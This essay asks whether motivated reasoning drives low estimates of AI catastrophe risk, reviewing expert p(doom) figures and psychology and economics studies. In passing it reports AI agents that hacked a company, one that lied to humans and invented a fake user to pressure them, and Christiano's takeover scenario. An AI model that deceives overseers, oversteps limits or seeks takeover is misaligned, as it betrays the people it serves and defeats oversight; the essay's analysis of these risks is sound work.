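# Motivated reasoning and low estimates of AI risk

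## The disagreement and the hypothesis

Motivated reasoning happens when the conclusion a person wants to reach affects how they handle evidence, usually without their noticing. It matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because many of the people who know the technology best also build it, invest in it or owe their careers to it, and because they disagree enormously about how dangerous it is. Some think advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over events. Others think the chance is too small to worry about. They may disagree because they read the arguments differently, but some may also give low estimates partly because they want the danger to be small.

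### How far apart the estimates lie

People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, collects the estimates of a dozen well-known people, and most of those estimates are listed below.

| Person | Known as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Technology investor | 0% |
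| Yann LeCun | AI researcher, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Entrepreneur with his own AI company | 10–30% |
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 46% |
| Dan Hendrycks | AI safety researcher | over 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer on AI risk | over 95% |
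| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.9% |

Neither end is typical, since AI researchers' estimates averaged 14.4% in a 2023 survey. But the people at both ends are credible. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and is just as calm about recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed the engineers for putting the agents in leaky test environments and called such failures "totally preventable".

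Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, though outlets differ over the number of nines. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he argues that keeping a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) under control forever would take what he calls a perpetual safety machine, which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password, but nobody gets a second try after a failure that kills everyone. He therefore argues that the most complex software ever written would have to work on the first attempt and stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

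The two men disagree about a fairly specific question, which is whether people will be able to find and repair the faults of very capable systems as they have with weaker ones. Yet their estimates are startlingly far apart, since the odds implied by 99.9% are about ten million times those implied by 0.01%.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, has recently become more specific. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano said that if development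 continues as fast as possible, the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip".

On a podcast published on 16 November, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year on the current path. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. Constantin also reports that one of his reasons for alarm was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

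The gap also appears in the wider public debate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has no AI company to defend, expressed scepticism about doomsday scenarios in a 2018 book and remains sceptical. He has a long-running argument with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

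Some of this spread is only apparent, because people are estimating different things. Grey and Segerie point out that many people give no time frame with their number, and that "doom" may mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or some other existential catastrophe. LeCun's remarks to Forlini concerned extinction. Christiano was talking about takeover, which he thinks would probably, but not certainly, kill many people. Yampolskiy was talking about a century in which somebody does build a superintelligence. The numbers are also imprecise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that appears in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) beside his own estimate of 10–20%. So it would be silly to look for a psychological cause of the difference between Hinton and Bengio. But different definitions don't seem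 able to explain the factor of ten million between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who have both talked about the end of humanity.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to build it. A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives to a particular bad outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI. A *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of that outcome the person would accept in exchange for the benefits of building AI. In the simplest case, a person goes ahead when their estimate is below their tolerance.

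| Person | Risk estimate | Risk tolerance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | Goes ahead |
| B | 10% | 5% | Stops |
| C | 10% | 15% | Goes ahead |

A and C both continue, but for different reasons, while B stops despite sharing C's estimate of the risk. If new research persuades A that the true figure is 10%, A will stop, because that exceeds A's tolerance of 5%. C already believed the figure was 10% and will carry on. To stop C, the research would have to push C's estimate past 15%, or something would have to change C's mind about how much risk the benefits justify, and research on AI systems is poorly suited to that.

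The tolerance is a judgement about what the benefits are worth and how bad the catastrophe would be, not about how AI systems behave. Let *B* be the value of a good outcome and *L* the loss in a catastrophe, both compared with not going ahead, and let *p* be the risk estimate. Someone who cares only about the expected result goes ahead when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). That fraction is the tolerance. A person with a tolerance of 5% treats the catastrophe as 19 times as bad as the good outcome is good. At 15%, the ratio is a little under six.

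Musk seems to be a real-life C. Axios gives his estimate as around 20%, and TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* sums up his position as pushing ahead because the probable good outcomes outweigh the bad. Anyone who tries to change such a person's mind by proving that the risk is 20% has misunderstood the disagreement. The rule is incomplete, however, because it assumes that the person's own choice determines whether the danger arises. The head of an AI company may have a high estimate and a low tolerance but go ahead anyway, believing that rivals will build the same system regardless and that stopping would reduce the risk only slightly.

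This distinction matters for any claim about motives, because wanting to go ahead can change either a person's estimate of the risk or the level of risk they accept. If B badly wants to build, B can come to think that the risk is 4%, or come to feel that 12% is an acceptable risk for curing cancer. In both cases, an observer sees B start building. Only the first change distorts B's picture of the facts, which is the kind of distortion at issue here.

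### Three kinds of stake

A *stake* is anything a person stands to gain or lose if people accept a belief. A financial stake is money, such as shares in an AI company, a salary from one, or a fund that has invested in several. A professional stake is a career or standing among colleagues, which a researcher can lose without losing money. An identity stake is membership in a group the person values, such as people who see themselves as building a better future. These stakes often occur together. LeCun, for example, runs a company and has a scientific reputation that rests on the technology whose risks are in dispute.

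A personal stake can raise someone's estimate of AI risk as well as lower it. A safety researcher's grants, reputation and friendships may depend on the danger being real. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. Executives may even gain from warnings about their own products.

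The suspicion that motives lie behind low estimates of AI risk goes back at least to 2018. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, first wrote a paper on the use of scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He then applied the psychology of motivated reasoning to the same sceptics in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), using climate change as his model. The people who reject climate science are mainly people who dislike government regulation. The physics of warming has no bearing on whether regulation is good, but they doubt the science because they dislike where it seems to lead.

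For AI, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* offers several such motives. Superintelligence threatens most people's view of technology as a tool under human control. It also threatens their sense of their own worth, since few would enjoy feeling superseded by a computer. AI researchers also have funding to protect. Inflated promises had repeatedly led to disappointment and then to an "AI winter" in which funding dried up, so researchers who remembered the last one had reason to play down talk of superintelligence. Baum's example is Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who warned that large claims would bring first investment and regulation and then another collapse. Baum also cites the writer Torres's suggestion that Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it spoils his story of progress through science, a motive that would not involve AI money.

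Baum acknowledged that this proved little. He conceded that a reader can only infer a person's motives from such texts, and he saw only hints that AI companies were spreading convenient falsehoods. He had no measurements of AI researchers, so he relied on what psychologists had found in other settings. The setting has also changed since 2018, when Baum still had to rebut Pinker's remark that, as far as Pinker knew, nobody was trying to build an AI with general abilities. The professional stake Baum described was a fear of hype and the bust that follows it, but in 2026 the more obvious pressure comes from investors who want more AI, faster.

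In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists conflict of interest as a source of scepticism, alongside others such as ignorance of the literature and expertise in the wrong branch of AI. He argues that people whose career, funding, prestige and stock options all depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe. He quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and he thinks any ethics panel would flag the conflict.

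The point about incentives is fair, but it is weak evidence about beliefs. Yampolskiy draws parallels with tobacco companies, which assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies, which denied a link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". A company whose managers know better is lying, so its example doesn't show whether a salary can change what an honest person thinks, and Yampolskiy himself describes the sceptics as smart and ethical people. He also starts from the view that the danger is real, which makes scepticism look like an error that needs explaining. A reader who shares LeCun's view could explain Yampolskiy's beliefs in the same way.

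### The argument, step by step

Without the rhetoric, the hypothesis has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Many of the people who decide how AI develops have stakes in its development.
2. Such stakes lower risk estimates.
3. So part of the disagreement about the facts comes from what people want.
4. So shared evidence will close less of the gap than one might hope.

The easiest part of the hypothesis to establish is that decision-makers have something to gain or lose. According to Axios, leading AI companies are under pressure from shareholders, investors and bosses to build quickly, and stock market flotations are likely to add to it. Beyond that, one needs only ordinary facts about who holds shares, who draws a salary and whose reputation is at risk.

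The hypothesis depends almost entirely on the claim that having a stake in AI *lowers* a person's estimate of its risk. Testing this means comparing the person's estimate with the one they would give without the stake, which nobody can observe directly. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% doesn't refute the claim, because he might have said 40% if he didn't run an AI company. LeCun's estimate doesn't confirm it, since he might have said the same as a retired professor. Lower average estimates within the industry wouldn't be enough to establish the claim either. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to take the jobs (a *selection effect*), and people who have the jobs may say what serves their financial interests rather than what they believe (*strategic misstatement*). The best evidence would come from experiments that assign stakes at random and then measure beliefs. Where such experiments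 aren't possible, the next best evidence would be data that follow the same people as their stakes change, or that separate what they say in public from what they think.

Even if both premises are true, motivated reasoning explains disagreement only if it affects some people more than others. If everyone had the same stake and it biased everyone equally, all the estimates would be too low, but nobody would disagree because of it. The effect also has to be large enough to notice beside the other sources of disagreement, such as different definitions, different time frames and honest differences of opinion about how AI will develop. Surveys that record both people's jobs and their estimates provide evidence about this.

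The last step depends on whether the stake only lowers the estimate a person starts with or also makes each new piece of evidence look weaker than it is. If it only lowers the starting estimate, enough good evidence, read fairly, will eventually remove the effect, but if it also weakens new evidence, the gap can survive a great deal of it. LeCun's and Christiano's comments on AI agents that got past their limits in 2026 hint at the second possibility but cannot establish it. LeCun attributed the incidents to badly designed test environments, while Christiano, in Field's report, described an agent that lied to the humans in its way and invented a fake user to put pressure on them. Two people can read such incidents differently because they began with different theories of how AI works, even if their interests play no part. Telling the two explanations apart requires studies that give opposing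 camps the same evidence and record how far each camp's estimates move.

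## What motivated reasoning is and what resembles it

People often believe what suits them, but that alone doesn't show that their wishes affected their beliefs. In the 1970s, critics within psychology pointed out that the results of every study offered as evidence of motivated reasoning could also be explained by what the participants already believed, which might have made the convenient conclusion look more plausible. The psychologist Ziva Kunda answered these critics in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), where she reviewed the experiments and proposed a mechanism. Researchers still use her terms.

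### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Kunda distinguishes between *accuracy goals*, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and *directional goals*, where a person wants a particular answer. For example, someone choosing a surgeon wants an accurate assessment, while someone who has already had the operation would like to hear that the surgeon was good.

Accuracy goals usually improve reasoning. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Telling people this only after they had seen the information made no difference, so wanting to be accurate seems to change how people take information in, rather than just making their answers more cautious.

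The most important part of Kunda's account is that directional goals don't let people believe whatever they like. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can build one. They don't notice that they are using only some of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

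An experiment by Kunda and William Klein illustrates both the bias and its limit. Students expected to play a history trivia game with a man who had just got a perfect score on some sample questions. The experimenters randomly assigned them to expect him as a partner or as an opponent. Those who expected a partner rated his knowledge of history more highly. Those who expected an opponent still rated him above average, since they could hardly ignore a perfect score, but they found reasons to be less impressed. Compared with the other group, they thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck mattered more.

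If Kunda is right, people's wishes should affect their conclusions most where the evidence leaves the most room for argument. The evidence on AI catastrophe leaves a lot of room, because there are no past cases to count and there are respectable arguments on both sides. Someone who wants a low estimate can find a decent case for it, and so can someone who wants a high one.

### From a wish to a conclusion

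One route is selective search, in which people look for arguments and rules that support the conclusion they want. Kunda's example is a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says the cab involved was green, and people have to judge how likely that is from the witness's reliability and the proportion of cabs that are green. They usually ignore the proportion. But people told to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use it, and they gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. The rule they used was correct and had been available to everyone. Kunda admits that the pretend lawyers may just have thought harder in general. Her review also covers only how people search what they already know, not how they choose what to read, but an investor who reads three rebuttals of a warning about AI and never opens the warning has searched selectively too.

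People can also reach the conclusion they want by scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. In a later study of caffeine and disease, readers who had reason to dislike the findings rated the research methods as less sound. They agreed with the other readers about which parts of the study were stronger, so they were still paying attention.

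Wishes can also bias recall. People whom experimenters had persuaded that toothbrushing was bad for them remembered brushing less often in recent weeks than people who had heard it was good for them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they may have inferred how often they had brushed from their new opinion of toothbrushing.

Kunda suggests that in all these cases the wish may only determine which question people ask. Someone who hopes a study is wrong asks whether it is flawed, and people tend to look for evidence that fits their question. That would explain why good intentions don't help much. In one experiment, people judged death penalty research more harshly when its results went against their views. Telling them to be objective made no difference, but asking them what they would have thought of the same study with the opposite result removed the bias.

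### The effect on a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to describe the bias exactly. It is simplest in odds, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant to the claim.

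Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, uses this formula to define motivated reasoning. Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. Someone who wants the truth works out the ratio from how the evidence came about, while a motivated reasoner, without realising it, works it out from what would follow if they took the evidence seriously. Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, focuses mainly on political groups, whose members give more weight to evidence that supports the group's beliefs, but his definition applies equally well to people protecting a salary or a scientific reputation.

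Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. They then read about an experiment in which an AI system deceived its supervisors. Assume that this result is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. One of them gives the result its full weight. The other, who works for an AI company, finds several reasons to doubt the experiment and treats the result as only 1.2 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. A third person starts with a lower estimate but weighs the result fairly.

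| Reader | Estimate before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio used | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reader | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Reader who discounts the result | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |
| Fair reader who started lower | about 4% | 0.4 to 9 | 3 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |

The last two readers end with the same estimate, so anyone who sees only that estimate can't tell which of them was biased. But after five independent results of the same strength, the two fair readers would be at 96% and 92%, while the one who discounts each result would be at only 22%. A biased reading therefore causes a more lasting error than a low starting estimate. Bias can also push estimates up. A safety researcher who treated the first result as having a ratio of 6 would go from 10% to 40%.

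Kahan distinguishes motivated reasoning from *confirmation bias*, in which people judge evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because a person's wishes may have produced both their existing beliefs and their reading of the new evidence. Researchers can tell them apart by changing what a person stands to gain or lose without changing their beliefs. Under confirmation bias, the person should read the evidence as before. Kahan and his colleagues have run experiments of this kind on political and cultural groups.

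### Other reasons for a low estimate

Besides strategic misstatement and selection effects, several other things can make people with a stake in AI give low estimates. One is a difference in priors, which can look like bias. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans reading a study that supports human-caused climate change. All six think it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. One Democrat's estimate of the probability that humans are causing climate change rises from 33% to 60%, so he changes sides. One Republican's rises from 1% to only 3%. The other two Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they rightly don't update. The Democrats' average estimate rises from about 64% to 81% while the Republicans' stays at about 26%, so the parties end up further apart even though all six treated the evidence fairly.

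Another possibility is that people trust different sources. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) points out that when a report contradicts much of what a person knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. Suppose a reader puts the risk from AI at 10% and the chance that a certain laboratory is competent at 50%. A competent laboratory would report danger 75% of the time if the danger were real and 25% of the time if it weren't, so this reader would expect it to report danger 30% of the time overall. An incompetent one would report danger half the time regardless. If the laboratory reports danger, the reader should raise the risk to about 16%, but should also lower the chance that the laboratory is competent to about 38%. To an outsider, the reader could seem to be discrediting the laboratory because its report was unwelcome.

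Some people don't know the arguments. An engineer who has never read about the control of advanced AI may give a low estimate of the risk without wanting it to be low. Someone with a higher risk tolerance may go ahead despite an ordinary estimate, leading an observer to infer wrongly that their estimate is low.

These explanations lead to different predictions. In the table, "the gap" is the difference between the estimates of people with a stake in AI and the estimates of people without one.

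| Explanation | A stake assigned at random | Anonymous answers | Payment for accuracy | New evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Estimates fall | Gap stays | Gap may shrink | People with a stake give it too little weight |
| Strategic misstatement | Stated estimates fall | Gap closes | Gap shrinks if the pay is high enough | Private estimates move normally, stated ones may not |
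| Selection effect | No change | Gap stays | Gap stays | Both groups give it the same weight |
| Different priors | No change | Gap stays | Gap stays | Both groups give it the same weight but end up in different places |
| Different trust in sources | No change | Gap stays | Gap stays | Weight depends on who reports it |
| Ignorance of the arguments | No change | Gap stays | Gap may shrink if people read up | People move a lot the first time they hear an argument |
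| Higher risk tolerance | Choices change but estimates don't | No gap in estimates | No gap in estimates | Estimates move normally but choices may not change |

Only motivated reasoning and strategic misstatement should make people's estimates fall when they acquire a stake by chance. Anonymous answers help to separate the two. More than one explanation may apply to the same person, so if anonymity halves the gap between people with and without a stake, the original gap could be part lying and part sincere belief.

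Paying people for accuracy may not settle whether their reasoning is motivated. Kunda thought that people who care about both accuracy and a particular answer might end up more biased, because they could put the extra effort into building a better case for the answer they want. She noted that nobody had yet seriously tested this. Payment is also hard to apply to AI risk, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Researchers can pay people only for predictions about nearer events, such as whether next year's systems will evade a certain safety test, and a person could be honest about those and still be biased about extinction.

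### Why a correlation can't decide

A selection effect alone can produce a correlation between working in AI and giving low risk estimates. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates put the risk at 5% and the other half at 15%. If AI companies hire 400 from the first group and 100 from the second, the average estimate will be 7% among those hired and 13% among the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind.

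Kunda found the same weakness in an early study of smokers, who were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may have wanted to disbelieve the report, but they may also have already thought smoking was fairly safe, which could be why they smoked.

One remedy is to record what people believed beforehand and compare only those who started with the same beliefs. *Reasoning about climate change* treats this as essential. If a link between people's politics and their reading of evidence disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, it seems right that the link is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning. But motives may still have played a part, because a person's prior beliefs depend partly on how they read earlier evidence. If an engineer has spent ten years discounting warnings about AI, a survey will record the resulting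 belief as a prior, and adjusting for it will remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

The political scientist Andrew Little has worked on this problem for several years. Economists call it an identification problem because the same data fit more than one cause. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) built a mathematical model of voters whose wishes distort their view of politicians. They found that these voters correspond to perfectly Bayesian voters with different preferences or different information. The readers who both finished at 12% are a small example. For any biased reader, one can imagine an unbiased reader with a different prior, or a different view of the source, who gives the same answer. Collecting more answers doesn't help unless researchers also know something about how each person reached theirs.

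One way to distinguish motivated reasoning from different priors is to change the order in which people learn things. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so the order shouldn't affect the final belief. But information that gives people a reason to want a certain answer can affect only how they read the evidence that comes after it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this idea in a study of ballot propositions, which citizens vote on directly. They randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw and whether people saw them before or after other information. A similar test for AI would give engineers the results of a safety experiment and tell half of them before seeing the results, and half afterward, that bad results would cancel their project. If the two halves then disagreed about the risk, different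 priors couldn't explain it.

In a 2024 conference paper, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that most researchers now accept that a convincing test of motivated reasoning has to change the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. This is hard because almost anything that makes people want a conclusion, such as learning that their party supports it, can also give them information about whether it is true.

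### An experiment with nothing to learn

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler avoided part of the problem by giving people uninformative evidence, so any change in their beliefs had to come from something else.

About 1,000 Americans answered questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler expected Republicans to want a high answer and Democrats a low one. Each person had to give the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, which is the median of their beliefs.

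They then saw a message saying either that the true answer was above their guess or that it was below. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Thaler didn't reveal which source had sent it, and asked people how likely it was to have come from True News.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can learn nothing about the source from this. Take a person who guessed 50. They have just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50, so True News was as likely to send "above" as "below", and so was Fake News. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, whatever the person's politics and however little they know about murder rates. Being slow to change one's mind makes no difference either, since there is no reason to change it. Thaler's model adds one more term to Bayes' rule:

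posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × effect of the motive

With a likelihood ratio of 1, only the effect of the motive can make people trust one message more than the other.

Thaler analysed 7,902 judgements on political subjects by the 897 people who passed his attention checks and preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party than if it didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was larger for stronger partisans and statistically significant for eight of the nine political subjects. On neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted the messages less than those that suited their party but more than those that didn't. They also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political questions. Their first guesses tended to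 be wrong in the direction they liked, and Fake News always pushed them further that way. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people, having registered his main predictions in advance, and got the same results.

He also paid people for accuracy. Each received $3 and a chance at another $10 that depended on how well they did. This makes it less likely that they were just cheering for their party, though $10 is not much and some may have chosen to cheer anyway.

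Thaler's result calls for some caution. He could assign messages at random but not political parties, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone acquires a new motive. He recruited his subjects through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kahan considers such workers unsuitable for studies of political bias, partly because they lean left and the conservatives among them may be unusual. More than twice as many of Thaler's subjects preferred the Democrats as preferred the Republicans. His messages were also uninformative, whereas real evidence about AI is informative. Earlier experiments tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad by giving them partly informative news, often about themselves. Thaler counts three studies that found they did and five that found no support for the idea. Some researchers have concluded that ordinary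 mistakes, such as changing one's mind too little whatever the news, matter much more than wishes do.

If people's trust in the messages centred on 50%, a gap of 9.1 points means that a welcome message raised the odds by a factor of about 1.2 and an unwelcome one lowered them by the same factor. In the AI example, a bias of that size would reduce a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2.5, so a reader who started at 10% would end up at 22% instead of 25%. That error is much smaller than stopping at 12%, and it could not by itself produce a gap nearly as large as the one between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates. However, the careers of Thaler's subjects did not depend on facts like the murder rate, so experiments that vary how much money people stand to gain are a better guide to how a salary or a block of shares might affect someone's reasoning.

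## Money and personal exposure

People who take a dangerous job for the money find the danger easier to live with if they believe it is small. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled this in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and they often relieve it by changing a belief. In the model, workers in a dangerous trade in effect choose how dangerous they believe it is. Believing it is less dangerous spares them fear now but leads to worse decisions about safety later.

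### Choosing how much danger to believe in

A simplified version of the model has two periods. In the first, a worker takes a dangerous job because it pays better, and no protection is available. The worker can believe the true probability of an accident or any lower one, and believing a higher probability causes more fear. In the second, the worker can buy equipment that removes the danger. The worker still holds the same belief, and buys the equipment only if the danger seems large enough to justify the price.

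Let *q* be the true probability of an accident, *A* the cost of an accident and *s* the price of the equipment. Let *F* be the cost of the fear felt by someone who believes the probability is *q*. Assume that fear is proportional to the believed probability, and that the equipment is worth buying, so *s* < *qA*.

A worker who denies the danger completely feels no fear but goes without the equipment, and so faces an expected loss of *qA*. The alternative is to believe in just enough danger to buy it, which means a probability of *s*/*A*. That costs *s* for the equipment plus *F* × *s*/(*qA*) in fear. Denial is cheaper when

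*qA* < *s* + *F* × *s*/(*qA*)

Suppose the probability of an accident is 1%, an accident costs $100,000, and the fear that comes from believing the full truth is as bad as losing $400. The expected loss from an accident without equipment is then $1,000.

| Price of equipment | Belief needed to buy it | Cost of that much fear | Total cost of buying | Cost of denial | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
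| $500 | 0.5% | $200 | $700 | $1,000 | Buys the equipment |
| $800 | 0.8% | $320 | $1,120 | $1,000 | Denies the danger and goes without |

A worker who felt no fear would buy the equipment at either price. The frightened worker buys it only at the lower price, and even then believes the danger is half what it really is. According to a summary of the original paper by FEE, a free-market think tank, Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws are needed because such workers misjudge what the equipment is worth to them. In the example, a law requiring the worker to buy the $800 equipment would save the worker $200 compared with denial. The worker could still believe the job was safe, and the equipment would make that belief true.

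The model assumes that people who are deceiving themselves have a lot of foresight. *Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) admits that this seems odd, since cognitive dissonance is an unconscious reaction. It argues that an unconscious reaction can still take its consequences into account, and that the assumption makes the theory easier to explain. Without foresight, the worker in the example might deny the danger even when the equipment cost $500. The model also assumes that a belief adopted for comfort carries over into later decisions. If people could feel safe at work and then use an accurate estimate in the shop, denial would do them no harm.

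### Playing down a danger before facing it

In *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam (2021) tested whether a small payment could change how dangerous people thought something was. He ran the experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic in Lund, a Swedish city where cafés had stayed open. The 434 students who completed the experiment began by rating the danger of visiting a café from 1 to 7. Islam then told them that they would get a voucher for a local café, randomly set at about $2 or about $12. Students who used their voucher had to rate the danger again just before going in, which they hadn't expected. Everyone rated it once more after the vouchers expired.

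About half of the students with the large voucher used it, compared with 9% of those with the small one. As infections in the region rose, students with the small voucher came to see cafés as more dangerous, while those with the large voucher came to see them as less dangerous. The difference between these changes was about 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the group to about the 41st percentile if the ratings follow a bell curve. That figure includes students who never used their voucher, and the effect came mainly from those who used it to eat inside.

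What students experienced in the café doesn't explain the change. Among those who used their voucher, perceived danger had already fallen by about 0.33 standard deviations before they went in, and it barely moved afterwards. It fell as much on busy days as on quiet ones, and students couldn't see the upstairs tables from the street. The students with the large voucher also hadn't looked up more information about Covid.

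The voucher mainly changed how students saw the danger to other people. Their worry about catching the virus and passing it on fell by about 0.28 standard deviations relative to the small-voucher group, while their worry about their own health fell by only about 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Islam suggests that the risk to others is harder to determine, which makes it easier to believe what is convenient. The effect was large among the more altruistic students and small among the less altruistic ones. He thinks altruistic people may be more sociable and so miss cafés more, but they may also have had more to justify.

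Islam had given a random half of the students facts about the long-term effects of Covid and about how young people endangered older ones. These facts raised the perceived danger by about 0.2 standard deviations, but he found no evidence that they weakened the voucher's effect. Students with the large voucher tended to remember their original ratings as lower than they had been, so they may not have noticed that they had changed their minds.

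Students could lower their ratings of danger and worry without changing any probability estimate, so Islam also asked them what percentage of new infections came from cafés and restaurants, and offered money for accuracy. The average answer fell by 3.3 percentage points more among students with the large voucher. This result is weaker than the others because the two groups' final answers did not differ significantly, and the effect appears only when the analysis accounts for how much each student's answer changed. The incentive was also weak, since only one student in each survey could win the money.

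The students could leave the voucher unused, but the workers in Orhun, Cohn and Raymond's *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2024) had less choice, because their employers had set a date for them to return to the workplace during the pandemic. As the date approached, people became more optimistic about how much returning would raise their risk of infection and how ill they would be if they caught the virus. The researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people working from home, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022). Those due back soon were also more pessimistic about the risk of staying at home.

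Employers didn't set the dates at random, and those with safer workplaces may have called people back earlier. But a safer workplace doesn't explain why people expected a milder illness if they got infected. The change was largest among people over 60 and people with medical conditions, as one would expect if people play down a danger to calm themselves, since these groups had the most to fear. Income, education and political beliefs made no difference.

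This seems to conflict with Islam's finding that people's worry about themselves hardly changed. The likely reason is that the two groups needed to justify different things. Healthy students in their twenties had little to fear from the virus but might feel guilty about infecting someone older, while an older worker with a heart condition who had to return to the office had good reason to fear for their own health.

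### Whether people believe what pays them

These studies involved ordinary people and fairly small decisions. The 2008 financial crisis let economists study professionals with far more money at stake. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, and many people later suspected that the bankers had known the housing market would collapse. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by checking what these bankers had done with their own homes.

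The researchers sampled midlevel managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, then used public records to trace the homes the managers had bought and sold. For comparison, they traced the homes of two groups with no special knowledge of housing: stock analysts at similar financial firms who didn't cover housebuilders, and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash should have sold before 2007, or at least avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006.

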